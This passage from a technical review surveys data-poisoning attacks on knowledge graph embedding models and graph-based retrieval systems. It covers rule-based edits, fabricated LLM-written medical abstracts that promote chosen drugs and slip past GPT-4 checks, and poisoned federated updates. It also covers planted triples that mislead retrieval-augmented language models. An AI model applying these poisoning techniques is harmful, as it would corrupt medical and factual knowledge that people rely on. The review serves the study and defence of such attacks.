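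To choose additions, Zhao and colleagues take the ten least confident rules for each relation and make them worse by replacing one relation in the "if" part. A random replacement would often produce a rule that never applies, such as one that requires a city to have a job. They therefore pick the relation that most often occurs with the original one:

$$\mathrm{cor}(r \to r_i) = \frac{\text{number of entities with both } r \text{ and } r_i}{\text{number of entities with } r}$$

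In one example, a bad rule is that people who studied in a city were born in that city's country. Applying it to the graph produces false facts, such as that James Cameron was born in the USA. These facts are still sensible, unlike many of CRIAGE's additions.

The main experiment deletes or adds 10% of the training triples, about 8,700 on WN18RR and 27,200 on FB15k-237. The MRR over the whole test set was:

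| 10% of training triples | WN18RR, TransE | WN18RR, DistMult | WN18RR, ComplEx | FB15k-237, TransE | FB15k-237, DistMult | FB15k-237, ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.202 | 0.393 | 0.449 | 0.294 | 0.254 | 0.270 |
| Random deletions | 0.183 | 0.355 | 0.401 | 0.268 | 0.235 | 0.251 |
| Rule-based deletions | 0.179 | 0.334 | 0.387 | 0.267 | 0.231 | 0.249 |
| Random additions | 0.187 | 0.396 | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.257 | 0.276 |
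| Rule-based additions | 0.154 | 0.244 | 0.333 | 0.248 | 0.239 | 0.259 |

On WN18RR, the rule-based additions cut DistMult's MRR by 38%, while random additions do no harm. DistMult's Hits@10 drops only from 52.9% to 47.7%, so most of the affected answers don't fall far. The choice of relation matters a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues replaced relations at random, DistMult kept an MRR of 0.399.

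The evidence for rule-based deletions is much weaker. On FB15k-237 they lower the MRR by at most 0.004 more than random deletions. They do better on Hits@10, the metric Zhao and colleagues emphasise, but the extra loss is still about one percentage point or less for these three models. The result also depends on the rule learner. With rules from another program, RNNLogic, the deletions did less damage than random ones to TransE on WN18RR, leaving Hits@10 at 46.9% compared with 45.2%. It isn't clear which regularities the attack uses on WN18RR, since its rules combine two facts and Jin and colleagues found no reliable rules of that kind in that dataset.

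Zhao and colleagues also tried to make older targeted attacks untargeted by aiming them at random training triples and using TransE's vectors to select the edits. On WN18RR, deletions chosen by cosine or gradient similarity harmed all three models in the table less than random deletions did. An attack that reliably corrupts chosen predictions can therefore be ineffective at degrading the model overall.

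According to Li and colleagues, *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-Targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the graph by replacing entities or relations, perturbs the training labels, and modifies the model's parameters directly. An outsider who edits facts can make only the changes to the graph. Changing parameters requires control of the model, and changing labels would normally require control of the training process, because the graph contains no negative triples. The method does not try to find the most harmful edits. Memariani and colleagues note that it selects triples at random, and they use its changes to the graph as the baseline for their own attack.

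### Sorting the facts by plausibility

Memariani and colleagues ask whether a model's scores reveal which training triples are worth altering. They score every triple in the training graph and sort the triples into ten equal bands, from least plausible (band 1) to most plausible (band 10). The attacker picks a band and alters randomly chosen triples in it. An attacker who alters 6% of the graph's triples this way alters 60% of the chosen band.

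The experiment covers eight models, including DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE, which treats relations as rotations. The five test graphs are FB15k-237, WN18RR, KINSHIP (family ties), UMLS (medical terms) and NELL-995-h100, a subset of the Never-Ending Language Learning project. Memariani and colleagues altered 2%, 4% or 6% of the training triples and repeated every setting with six random seeds. They report 9,792 runs, but the design as described comes to 8,160, counting one clean run, three random baselines and 30 attacks on individual bands for each combination of model, graph and seed. The reported total would fit six graphs instead of five.

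At the largest budget, the MRR of two familiar models fell by these percentages:

| 6% of triples altered | DistMult, random | DistMult, worst band | ComplEx, random | ComplEx, worst band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 8.4% | 13.3% | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| UMLS | 14.7% | 16.5% | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| FB15k-237 | 8.2% | 12.4% | 6.6% | 11.8% |
| NELL-995-h100 | 2.9% | 11.9% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| WN18RR | 12.2% | 13.5% | 17.2% | 25.8% |

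The largest loss in the study is 44.5%, for a model called DualE on WN18RR, where random changes already cost 30.9%.

These comparisons favour the attack because each "worst band" figure is the largest average loss among ten bands, compared with a single random baseline. If the bands made no difference and all eleven results varied only by chance, the largest of the ten would still beat the baseline in 10 out of 11 cases on average, or about 109 of the 120 combinations of graph, model and budget. The reported attack beats it in 115. Some of the figures also look noisy. For the Keci model on FB15k-237, altering 2% of the graph lowers the MRR by 12.9%, while altering 4% lowers it by only 10.8%.

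A real attacker would also have to choose the band before seeing the results. A fairer test would pick the worst band using some of the runs and measure its damage in others.

The pattern across the bands is better evidence than the size of the losses. Memariani and colleagues used a paired t-test across the seeds to compare each band with the baseline. On the three denser graphs, KINSHIP, UMLS and FB15k-237, the significant losses cluster in the upper bands, though losses in the highest band are significant less often. On the two sparse graphs, NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR, the significant losses shift towards the low and lower-middle bands. So many tests will produce some significant results by chance, but those would be scattered over all the bands.

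Memariani and colleagues suggest that damage depends both on how much a fact shaped the vectors and on how many other facts could take its place. In a dense graph, the model has hardly learned its lowest-scoring facts, so losing them changes little. Many other facts support the highest-scoring ones, so altering those just below the top does the most harm. In a sparse graph, a low-scoring fact may be one of the few that mention a rare entity, and replacing it removes much of what the model has learned about that entity. The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the support for individual facts. The pattern also varies between models trained on the same graph.

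Memariani and colleagues simulate the score queries by training a surrogate model for 100 epochs on the full training graph and scoring all the triples with it in one pass. The study therefore doesn't show how well the attack would work if a real prediction service limited queries or rounded its scores. But anyone who can read the training graph can also train a surrogate, and then wouldn't need to query the victim model.

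## Can an attacker make a chosen false link rank high?

Most of the attacks so far lower the rank of a true fact. An attacker who wants a particular drug to appear as a treatment for a disease has to raise the rank of a false one. This is harder because the chosen false answer must overtake every other entity to rank first, while the true answer loses first place as soon as any one entity overtakes it.

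The toy graph shows the difference. For the query (Ana, $r$, ?), Ben scores 4, Cara 3, Eve 2 and Dan 1. The table gives the shortest distance that one vector has to move, while the others stay where they are, before the order changes:

| Attacker's aim | Moving the answer's own vector | Moving Ana's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ben loses first place | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Dan takes first place | 1.34 | 2.24 |

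Ben ties with Cara once his vector reaches (1.8, 0.6). Dan's vector has to move three times as far, to (1.6, 1.2), for him to tie with Ben. Moving Ana's vector instead takes an even larger change, because Dan can't rank first until her vector has shrunk to zero and begun to grow in another direction. This graph has only four candidates, whereas a false answer in FB15k-237 may start behind thousands. The decoys that Bhardwaj and colleagues used are a limited form of promotion, since their attacker could pick whichever false answer looked easiest to raise.

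### Reversing the sign

To promote a triple with the method of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker moves the entity's vector along the gradient instead of against it:

$$\epsilon^* = +\alpha\,\frac{\partial f(s,r,o)}{\partial e_s}$$

The benefit formulas for additions and deletions stay the same but use the new shift. This shift can raise the false triple's score and still leave it further behind a competitor. For the false triple (Ana, $r$, Dan), the gradient with respect to Ana's vector is (1, 0), and a step of 0.5 moves that vector from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2). Dan's score rises from 1 to 1.5, but Ben's rises from 4 to 5, so the gap between them grows from 3 to 3.5.

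Moving Dan works better, because his vector has no part in his rivals' scores. With DistMult and a weight of 1 on both terms, the benefit of adding a fact $(s_j, r_j, \text{Dan})$ becomes

$$\eta^+ = \alpha\,\langle\, e_s \circ e_r,\; e_{s_j}\circ e_{r_j}\,\rangle$$

The attacker should therefore add facts that make Dan the answer to questions resembling (Ana, $r$, ?).

The most obvious fact to add is the false triple itself. In the CRIAGE formula, this means setting $z' = z$, which makes the estimated change in score positive as long as the Hessian is positive definite. The increase may still be too small to make the false link rank high. With the identity matrix as the Hessian, as in the earlier example, adding (Ana, $r$, Dan) raises Dan's score by about 0.68 to 1.68, but he still ranks last, behind Eve with 2.

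The effect of training on Dan's triple depends on the loss. A logistic loss treats each triple separately and already gives Dan's triple a probability of 0.73, so training pulls his vector only weakly. Some models instead use a softmax loss, which divides a probability of 1 among all the candidates. Dan's share is then 0.03. The pull on his vector is proportional to the gap between his probability and 1, so it starts out 3.6 times as strong. Under this loss, the model fits a planted fact well only if it ranks the planted answer above all the others.

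### Chains of false facts

A false triple planted directly is easy to find, so some attackers surround it with supporting facts instead. *MaSS* describes an attack that plants paths from the subject to the chosen object. When searching for these paths, the attack also tries to leave the model's other predictions unchanged. The paper's theoretical analysis concludes that, without access to the model, the attack's success depends on how plausible the triples on the path are. The experiments cover six KGE models.

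If that conclusion is right, it helps explain why composition attacks, which picked the least plausible chain, had so little effect in the study of inference patterns.

*Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) and *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) deal with a related kind of model, which answers questions that take several steps through a graph. The attacker wants every question that contains a certain pattern to lead to one chosen answer, and other questions to come out as before. The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker treats the vectors of the entities in the pattern as free and finds values that produce the chosen answer. In the second, the attacker looks for facts that would push training towards those values. For each possible fact $(v, r, v')$, the 2023 paper computes

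$$\text{fit}(v, r, v') = -\Delta\big(\psi_r(\phi_v),\, \phi_{v'}\big)$$

where $\phi_v$ is the optimised vector of $v$, $\psi_r$ is the operation that relation $r$ applies to it, and $\Delta$ is a distance. For TransE this would be the ordinary score, computed with the attacker's preferred vectors. The attacker adds the facts with the best fit, up to the budget.

CRIAGE often adds absurd facts. The 2023 attack avoids them by considering a relation only if it already links entities of the same two categories somewhere in the graph. For example, it can add the claim that a piece of malware launches a certain kind of attack, because other malware does.

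### One false abstract among 3.8 million

The most detailed evidence on promotion comes from medicine. Researchers build medical knowledge graphs by running software over the abstracts of published papers, and use KGE models to suggest which drugs might treat which diseases. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attack called Scorpius can promote a drug by adding one fabricated abstract to the collection.

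Their graph came from 3,818,528 abstracts and contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. The software that builds it finds the names of drugs, diseases and genes in each sentence. It then extracts the chain of words that connects two names grammatically and looks up which relation that chain usually expresses. If different papers give different relations for the same pair, the software uses the majority relation.

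This procedure explains why one abstract among millions can matter. When no real paper connects a drug with a disease, the fabricated abstract is the only evidence about that pair. The graph contains each link only once, however many papers support it, so the false link counts as much in training as a link that a thousand trials support. The attacker's abstract competes only with the few links around its drug and disease (the average node in this graph has about ten), not with the other 3.8 million abstracts.

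Yang and colleagues tested the two halves of the process separately before combining them. For the ranking, they wrote the false link between drug and disease straight into the graph, retrained, and looked up the drug's rank among all drugs for that disease. They used DistMult, ConvE and ComplEx, all with a softmax loss. The targets were the 80 drugs that occur most often in the literature, each paired with five random diseases:

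| Promoted drugs | Before | After one false link |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Ranked in the top ten | 1.9% | 64.3% |

The study has no random baseline, but this matters little here because the targets are random pairs. Nearly all of them start outside the top ten, and retraining noise alone would not move most of them into it.

More than a third of the drugs stayed out of the top ten even though the model had trained on the exact false link the attacker wanted it to predict. ConvE resisted the attack more than the other two models did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its network parameters, which change little when a single link is added because all nodes and links share them.

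The extraction test used 2,000 drug-disease pairs with no link in the graph. The names in each pair were swapped into a real abstract picked for that pair. Each of four extraction programs recorded a false link for at least 30% of the pairs. When 60% of the words were replaced at random, which left the text barely readable, each program still recorded a false link for at least 20%. The programs respond to the grammar around the two names, whether or not the rest of the abstract makes sense.

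### How Scorpius picks a link

The complete attack doesn't have to plant the target link itself. It collects about 20 nodes around the drug and 20 around the disease, lists all possible links between them, and drops those that the graph already contains or whose combination of types never occurs in it. Each remaining link $x$ then gets two scores. The poisonous score estimates how much adding $x$ would help the target $t$:

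$$g(t)^{\top} H^{-1} g(x)$$

This is the influence score from the 2021 attribution study, except that the target is false and the attacker adds an absent triple instead of deleting an existing one. (The printed derivation seems to be missing a minus sign, but only this form fits the meaning Yang and colleagues give the score.) Because the gradients come from a softmax loss, the score also reflects what happens to the rival drugs, which Zhang and colleagues' formula leaves out.

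The second score measures concealment and is simply the clean model's plausibility for $x$. Yang and colleagues turn both scores into probabilities and multiply them. Since each probability is an exponential of its score, this is the same as adding the two scores and picking the link with the highest total:

$$\max_x \; g(t)^{\top} H^{-1} g(x) + f(x)$$

Nothing in the formula puts the two on a common scale, so the one that varies more between candidates will mostly decide the choice.

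A language model then writes an abstract around a sentence that states the chosen link, and a second, biomedical language model rewrites the abstract to make it read more like a real one and to ensure that the extraction software still finds the link. The finished abstract affected the rankings almost as much as adding the link directly to the graph.

Yang and colleagues report that one abstract moved 71.3% of drug-disease pairs "from the top 1,000 to the top ten". This presumably means 71.3% of the pairs that started in the top 1,000, because even the direct link put only 64.3% of all promoted drugs in the top ten. A drug that the model already ranks in the top 1,000 is easier to promote than a random one.

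The main results also don't separate the cases in which Scorpius planted the target link from those in which it planted a different one, and the two affect users differently. If Scorpius planted the target link, the graph already contains the false claim that the drug treats the disease, and the KGE model only reproduces it. A user who looks for new treatments and hides the recorded ones wouldn't see the drug among the predictions. If Scorpius planted a different link, the model inferred the false treatment, and a search of the graph for that treatment would find nothing.

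Yang and colleagues also tried to promote a drug for all diseases at once, this time ranking drugs by PageRank, which treats a node as important if important nodes point to it. The embeddings no longer determined the ranking but still supplied each link's concealment score. The poisonous score favours links from important nodes with few outgoing links, because these nodes pass on more of their importance through each link. Of the ten drugs that gained the most, four reached the top ten with four added links. In this experiment, a single abstract had much less effect than a link written directly into the graph.

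### Which checks caught it

The main check was a filter that removes suspicious extracted links before training, which Yang and colleagues ran at three levels of strictness. At the low and medium levels, the promoted drugs still rose substantially in the rankings. At the high level they rose much less, but the filter also removed many genuine links, and the graph's predictions got worse. The attacker in these experiments could consult the filter and skip any link it would reject. A real attacker could do this only with a good guess at how the filter works.

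Checking the text did not work well. With GPT-4 as the judge, 78.2% of the fabricated abstracts passed even the strict setting, and human evaluators could not easily tell them from real ones. Newer models might judge better than GPT-4, but the attacker can use them too.

A graph built from a year of bioRxiv preprints, which are biology papers that have not been through peer review, was easier to poison than a graph with the same number of nodes from Medline, a database of mostly peer-reviewed work. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers, but they didn't match the graphs by number of links. The preprint graph may just have been sparser, and sparse graphs have been easier to poison throughout this literature. Peer review might well keep fabricated papers out, but they didn't test this, because they added the fabricated abstract directly to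 each collection.

Rare and newly introduced drugs were also easier to promote, probably for the same reason: few other facts constrain their vectors. The main experiment used the most frequently mentioned drugs, so it may understate the risk for a little-known product, the kind someone would have a motive to promote.

### Poisoning a model without touching its graph

Federated learning lets participants such as hospitals or banks train a model together without showing each other their data. Each participant trains on its own graph and sends only the resulting vectors to a central server. The server combines the vectors of entities that several participants share, typically by averaging, and sends the result back for another round of training.

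An outsider can't edit the victim's graph in this setting, but a dishonest participant can send false vectors. Suppose three participants share the toy entities, and two honest ones both report Dan's vector as (1, 0). If the third reports (1, 6), the average is (1, 2). With Ana, Ben and $r$ unchanged, (Ana, $r$, Dan) now scores 5, above Ben's 4. The dishonest participant had to send three times the change it wanted because the average included two honest vectors, and a change that large could expose the attack. A dishonest server can do this more easily, by sending (1, 2) directly to the victim and the correct average to everyone else.

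Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding*, developed the first attack of this kind that targets specific false facts. The attacker does not initially know which relations the victim's graph contains and has to infer them. Shared entity vectors can reveal these relations because, in TransE for example, all pairs linked by the same relation are about the same displacement apart. The attacker then makes up false triples with the inferred relation and trains a private copy of the model, called a shadow model, on them. This produces entity vectors that fit the false facts, which the attacker passes on through the shared average.

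A single poisoned update would soon lose its effect, because the victim trains on its own true facts again every round, which moves the vectors back. Zhou and colleagues therefore adjust the shadow model as training proceeds and send a new update each time. They report that the attack against TransE on WN18RR succeeded on 100% of its false facts and hardly affected the model's normal accuracy. This headline figure is for one model on a sparse graph whose vectors are easy to move, and other combinations may be harder to attack.

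This attack also defeats the most natural precaution, checking every fact in the victim's own graph, because the false triples exist only on the attacker's computer.

### Systems that read the graph directly

Much of the work on promotion in 2025 and 2026 concerns language models that look up facts in a graph before answering a question. These systems don't retrain on the graph, so the model has to retrieve the false fact and use it when answering. The results therefore can't be applied to KGE models, but they do show how much effect a few false links can have.

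In *RAG Safety*, the attacker uses a language model to propose wrong answers of the right type, then adds triples that complete a chain from the question's topic to one of them. For a question about which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in, a single link between Manchester and England can produce the answer "United Kingdom". The systems retrieved at least one planted triple for more than 90% of the attacked questions. They did not always use it, because a language model sometimes answers from what it learned in training instead of from the retrieved triples. The attack was most effective against the models that were best at reasoning over graphs.

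Other attacks, like Scorpius with abstracts, target graphs that a language model builds from documents. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) describes planting a competing version of a relation that many questions depend on, so that one text affects all of them. The system could notice a bare contradiction between the two versions, so the attacker had to add a story that reconciled them. *KEPo* (2026) links the false texts for different questions into one large cluster, which carries more weight than smaller ones when the system searches the graph.

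### Getting a false fact into a real graph

Promoting a false link mostly requires adding facts, so it suits an open graph better than many of the attacks in earlier sections. According to *RAG Safety*, anyone can add facts to Wikidata and similar graphs, but changing or deleting existing ones often requires extra permissions. The most damaging attacks on WN18RR delete facts, which an ordinary contributor to an open graph may not be able to do.

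Timing also helps the attacker, because a false edit only has to be in the graph on the day the model's owner copies it. If a moderator removes the edit a week later, its effect on the model remains until the next retraining. How quickly moderators remove ordinary vandalism is therefore only a rough guide to the risk, especially since an attacker may choose plausible facts to get past them. None of these experiments put edits through a real moderation process.

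Automatic extraction removes the moderator, and Yang and colleagues point out that many existing pipelines accept preprints, which almost anyone can upload. They name drug-discovery projects that rely on graphs from the literature, including one on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. They do not describe anyone deliberately poisoning such a graph, and they added their own fabricated abstracts only to their own copy of the collection. A real case could be hard to recognise, because the visible trace would be one unremarkable paper and a drug that had moved up a list, and a genuine paper reporting a new treatment leaves the same trace.

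## How does the damage grow with the number of edits?

In the Scorpius experiment, planting one link per promoted drug put 64% of those drugs into the top ten. On FB15k-237, deleting one well-chosen link per target did only slightly more harm than deleting a random one. Researchers count edits in different ways, so we have to put the published edit budgets on a common scale before we can work out what more edits would achieve.

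### Converting one budget into another

Zhang and colleagues define the budget as the number of edits per target, Memariani and colleagues define it as a share of the training graph, and Banerjee and colleagues limit total risk instead of the number of edits. In *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (2024), the attacker changes the subject or relation of k% of the triples in each mini-batch, the small group of triples that the model trains on in one step. If the attacker draws a new 2% each time, about 87% of all triples change at least once over 100 passes through the data, but each one is correct about 98% of the time. This attack differs from editing 2% of the graph, which makes the same 2% of triples wrong throughout training.

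The table converts some budgets from earlier sections:

| Experiment | Edits per target | Edits in total | Share of training triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution attacks, FB15k-237 | 1 | 100 | 0.04% |
| Attribution attacks, WN18RR | 1 | 100 | 0.12% |
| Direct additions, FB15k | 8 | 800 | 0.17% |
| Indirect additions, FB15k | 60 | 6,000 | 1.2% |
| Symmetry attacks on DistMult, WN18RR | up to 2 | up to 2,630 | 3.0% |
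| Composition attacks on TransE, FB15k-237 | up to 4 | up to 21,436 | 7.9% |
| Untargeted alterations, WN18RR | no targets | 1,737 to 5,210 | 2% to 6% |

The study of inference patterns attacked 1,315 DistMult targets on WN18RR at once, so its budget of two edits per target can change more of the graph than the smallest untargeted attack does. Researchers combine targets to save time, because they then have to retrain the model only once. An attacker with a single target would add at most two triples to a graph of 86,835.

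Attacking many targets together can also distort the results, because the edits for one target may affect the others. This effect seems small on WN18RR. When the same study made a similar number of random additions across the whole graph, the MRR of DistMult's targets fell only from 0.90 to 0.88.

For a single target triple, the most informative measure is the share of its neighbourhood that the attacker changes. The average entity appears in 4.2 training triples in WN18RR and 37 in FB15k-237, so a target with two average entities has about 8 neighbouring triples in WN18RR and 75 in FB15k-237. One deletion removes about 12% of the neighbourhood in WN18RR and 1.3% in FB15k-237, where removing the same share as in WN18RR would take about nine deletions. The comparison is rough because test triples tend to involve well-connected entities and a few hubs raise the averages.

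### The few curves that exist

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published the clearest curves of damage against number of edits. They varied the budget of their direct attacks against TransE on WN18 and plotted additions and deletions separately. In both plots the damage kept growing, but each extra edit contributed less than the one before. They attribute this to the attack making the most valuable edits first and then running out of them.

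The curve would probably flatten even if every edit were equally good. Take the simplified TransE from the section on gradients, where an entity's vector settles at the average of the positions that its facts imply. If the entity has $n$ true facts and the attacker adds $m$ false ones that all imply the same wrong position, the vector moves a fraction

$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

of the way there. The average WN18 entity has about seven training triples. One false fact then moves its vector 13% of the way, six move it 46% and twenty move it 74%. The first six additions achieve more than the next fourteen.

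For deletions, the damage may also level off because MRR can't fall below zero. A single chosen deletion per target already lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.11, so further deletions could lower it by at most another 0.11.

Lawrence and colleagues' tests of Gradient Rollback provide some evidence on multiple deletions from FB15k-237. Random deletions also changed many of DistMult's top answers, so the relevant figure is the difference between Gradient Rollback and random deletion. For DistMult, this difference was 3 percentage points with one deletion, 13 with ten and 26 with about 2,900. For ComplEx, it was −4, 11 and 12 points. One deletion therefore had almost no advantage over random deletion, ten had some, and for ComplEx thousands more added little. Each model was tested with only three budgets, so the shape of the curve between them is unknown.

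A larger budget can also add edits that work against each other. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* varies both the number of planted facts in its attack on multi-step questions and the amount of misleading evidence the attacker attaches to the questions. With either budget fixed, a small increase in the other made the attack much more successful. The paper suggests that a large budget may add many noisy facts that interfere with one another, because the attack ranks all possible facts by fit and takes the best ones without checking how they combine. The direct attack of Zhang and colleagues chooses its edits the same way.

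Untargeted damage grows more evenly, at least over the small range that Memariani and colleagues tested. On WN18RR, randomly altering 2%, 4% and 6% of the graph lowered DistMult's MRR by 4.3%, 7.9% and 12.2%, a nearly linear increase.

These few results give only weak support for any general claim about budgets. Most targeted studies, including Li and colleagues' 2025 study, fix the budget at one edit. None of the attack studies covered so far tests one method on the same FB15k-237 targets with different budgets, such as one, two, five and ten edits.

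### The price of staying at a distance

The larger budgets that Zhang and colleagues gave their indirect attacks mostly failed to make up for the influence lost on the way to the target. The table shows how much lower the MRR was after chosen edits than after random ones, averaged over TransE, TransR and RESCAL:

| Graph and type of edit | Direct edits per target | Extra damage | Indirect edits per target | Extra damage |
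|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, additions | 8 | 0.02 | 60 | 0.02 |
| FB15k, deletions | 4 | 0.07 | 20 | 0.04 |
| WN18, additions | 6 | 0.14 | 20 | 0.06 |
| WN18, deletions | 1 | 0.32 | 5 | 0.06 |

On FB15k, 60 indirect additions do about as much damage as eight direct ones, and neither does much. On WN18, a single direct deletion does more than five times as much damage as five indirect ones. Indirect additions also take about four times as long to choose as direct ones, and indirect deletions about nine times as long.

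The simple averaging model predicts that an indirect edit on FB15k has about 1/65 of the effect of a direct one. In these figures, it has between an eighth and a fifth of the effect. But the effects on FB15k are so small that chance could account for much of the difference.

### Why sparse graphs break sooner

With one deletion per target, the most effective attack against each model does more damage on WN18RR than on FB15k-237. The basic reason is that each fact about an entity matters more when there are fewer of them. In the averaging model, one of four facts supplies a quarter of the evidence for the entity's vector, while one of 37 supplies less than 3%. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their targets had far fewer neighbouring triples in WN18RR than in FB15k-237. They compared medians because the number of neighbours in FB15k-237 varies so widely that a mean would be misleading.

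The relevant measure of sparsity is the number of triples per entity, and a graph with few triples per entity can still have many per relation. Memariani and colleagues count the fewest triples per entity in WN18RR, out of their five graphs, but also the most per relation, about 8,455 compared with 1,309 in FB15k-237. If attacks worked mainly by changing relation vectors, WN18RR should be the hardest of the five to poison.

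WN18RR is sparser than FB15k-237, but it also contains symmetric relations, so for many targets the reversed triple alone carries most of the evidence. The results for TransE help separate these two explanations. Bhardwaj and colleagues list the relations of its 15 targets on WN18RR, and none is symmetric: eight link a term to its subject area, and the rest are part-whole, membership or instance relations. The best deletions still lowered the MRR to 0.54, compared with 0.82 for random ones. On FB15k-237, the corresponding figures for TransE were 0.62 and 0.71. A sparse graph therefore seems more fragile even without reversed triples, although 15 targets are too few to say by how much. A better test would remove triples from FB15k-237 at random and repeat the attack at several densities.

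The disadvantage of sparse graphs largely disappears when the attacker can alter a fixed percentage of the facts rather than a fixed number. Altering 6% of a graph affects about 6% of the facts around an average entity, whether that entity has four facts or a hundred. Random alterations at this rate reduced DistMult's MRR by 14.7% on UMLS, which is dense, and by 12.2% on WN18RR. The drop was only 2.9% on NELL-995-h100, which is nearly as sparse as WN18RR. Density therefore helps against an attacker who can make only a handful of edits, but much less against one who controls a fixed share of the graph's sources.

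### Why one deletion does more than one addition

On WN18RR, the best single deletion per target lowers DistMult's MRR by 0.62 more than a random deletion, while the best single addition lowers it by only 0.10 more than a random addition. Li and colleagues found a similar gap with LLMAtKGE in 2025 (0.67 for deletions and 0.05 for additions) and noted that additions also did less damage than deletions with the other methods they compared.

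Part of the reason is that a deletion removes evidence for the target, while an addition has to outweigh all of it. If the graph contains (Ben, $r$, Ana), deleting it removes DistMult's strongest evidence for (Ana, $r$, Ben). If the attacker instead adds a false fact about Ben, the model still trains on (Ben, $r$, Ana) in every pass through the data.

Training can fit the false fact (Ben, $r$, Dan) by moving Ben, Dan or both. Suppose each existing fact holds its entity in place like a spring, and the false fact is an equally stiff spring that pulls on Ben and Dan until they have moved a combined distance $D$. If Dan could not move and Ben had four facts, Ben would move by $D/5$. If Dan also has four facts and can move, Ben moves by only $D/6$. If Dan has just one fact, Ben moves by $D/9$ and Dan moves four times as far. An attacker who links the target to an obscure entity may therefore mostly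 distort the obscure entity. Linking the target to a well-connected entity should have more effect, though none of these studies tests this directly.

The last reason is that the search for additions was weaker than the search for deletions. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate the effect of each possible deletion but not of the triples they add. The symmetry attacks, which add at most two triples per target, lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR by 0.29 more than random additions did. Their targets and budget differ from those of the single-edit study, but additions can clearly do more damage than the figure of 0.10 suggests.

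The gap is also much narrower on FB15k-237, where the best deletions lowered DistMult's MRR by 0.10 more than random deletions did, and the best additions lowered it by 0.04 more than random additions. For TransE on WN18RR, random additions did more damage than random deletions (an MRR of 0.76 after additions and 0.82 after deletions), though again for only 15 targets.

### When several facts support the same prediction

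Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that a single deletion can fail on FB15k-237 because other facts support the same prediction. They cite a 2019 study by Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang on how accurately influence functions estimate the effects of groups of training examples, and they planned to try such methods on KGE models.

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose $k$ facts support the target (Ana, $r$, Ben) so directly that training on any of them is like training on the target itself. Let $x$ be the target's score. Under a logistic loss, with a small penalty that pulls the score back towards zero, training minimises

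$$k\,\log(1+e^{-x}) + 0.05\,x^2$$

Solving this for different values of $k$ gives the following scores:

| Supporting facts left | Target's score | Loss from the latest deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | – |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

If the runner-up has a score of 1.5, the target keeps first place after two deletions and loses it after the third. A researcher who tested only one deletion would conclude that the prediction is robust.

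Adding up influence estimates leads to the same mistake. With three facts in place, each contributes a gradient of 0.081 with respect to the score, and the second derivative of the whole loss is 0.32. Dividing the first number by the second gives an estimated effect of 0.25 for one deletion, close to the true value of 0.3. The estimates for all three facts add up to 0.75, less than a third of the true drop of 2.4. They assume that each remaining fact's gradient stays the same, but it grows as the other facts are deleted, because the model assigns the remaining facts a lower probability. By the time only one fact is left, its gradient has doubled.

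With redundant support, damage therefore grows very little at first and then steeply, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found on WN18. This would fit the Gradient Rollback results for FB15k-237, where ten deletions had a far larger effect than one. The single-edit experiments may have covered only the initial period of slow growth, so their weak results on FB15k-237 do not show that five deletions would be harmless.

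Finding the best group of triples to delete is harder than finding the best single triple. A target with 75 neighbouring triples has 67,525 possible groups of three, and estimating each triple's influence separately can miss the best group. An attacker could instead delete one triple, retrain a copy of the model, estimate the influences again and repeat. For three deletions, this takes only a few training runs per target. Kelpie's search for combinations is loosely similar, but it displaced only 14 of 50 predictions using four times as many deletions on average, compared with 11 for single deletions. Either few of those 50 predictions depended on small groups of facts, or Kelpie's filter discarded some of the facts that mattered.

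### How much of the drop comes from the attack?

On FB15k-237, most of the damage that Bhardwaj and colleagues report also occurs with random edits. One random deletion beside each target lowers DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.66.

One cause is the way researchers choose their targets. Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions. It ranks the correct answer first in every training run for 15 of them, in half of the runs for another 20, and never for the rest. A typical run gets 15 + 10 = 25 questions right. If researchers take these 25 as their targets and retrain on the same graph, the new model gets all of the first 15 right but only about 5 of the other 10. Hits@1 on the targets drops from 100% to 80%, which looks like the effect of an attack even though no triple has changed. Hits@1 on the whole test is still 25%, because the new model also gets about 5 questions right that the old one missed.

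This is regression to the mean, and its size depends on how much a model's predictions vary between runs. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin measured this variation in *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) for seven models on three graphs, including WN18RR and FB15k-237. They trained each model five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices, and compared the five runs' answers to every test query.

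The average scores hardly changed between runs. DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.002. But for most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave the same top answer to at most about 60% of the queries. RotatE was especially unstable. On FB15k-237, two of its runs shared an average of 4.3 entities in their top ten, and all five runs produced the same top ten for only 54 of 40,932 queries. The vectors also varied. When Méroué and colleagues compared each entity's ten nearest neighbours in two DistMult runs on FB15k-237, an average of only 5.6 were the same.

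TransE was much steadier, giving the same top answer in at least 80% of cases. This matches the attack results on FB15k-237. After random deletions beside the target, TransE kept an MRR of 0.71 in the 2021 study, the highest of the four models. In the 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues it kept 0.76, again the highest of the models tested.

Méroué and colleagues included wrong answers when they measured instability, and these probably change more easily than correct ones. When Betz and colleagues retrained DistMult on the unchanged graphs, the targets kept an MRR of 0.992 on WN18RR and 0.865 on FB15k-237. So retraining noise is a serious problem for attack studies on FB15k-237 but a minor one on WN18RR, where many correct predictions have a reversed triple to support them.

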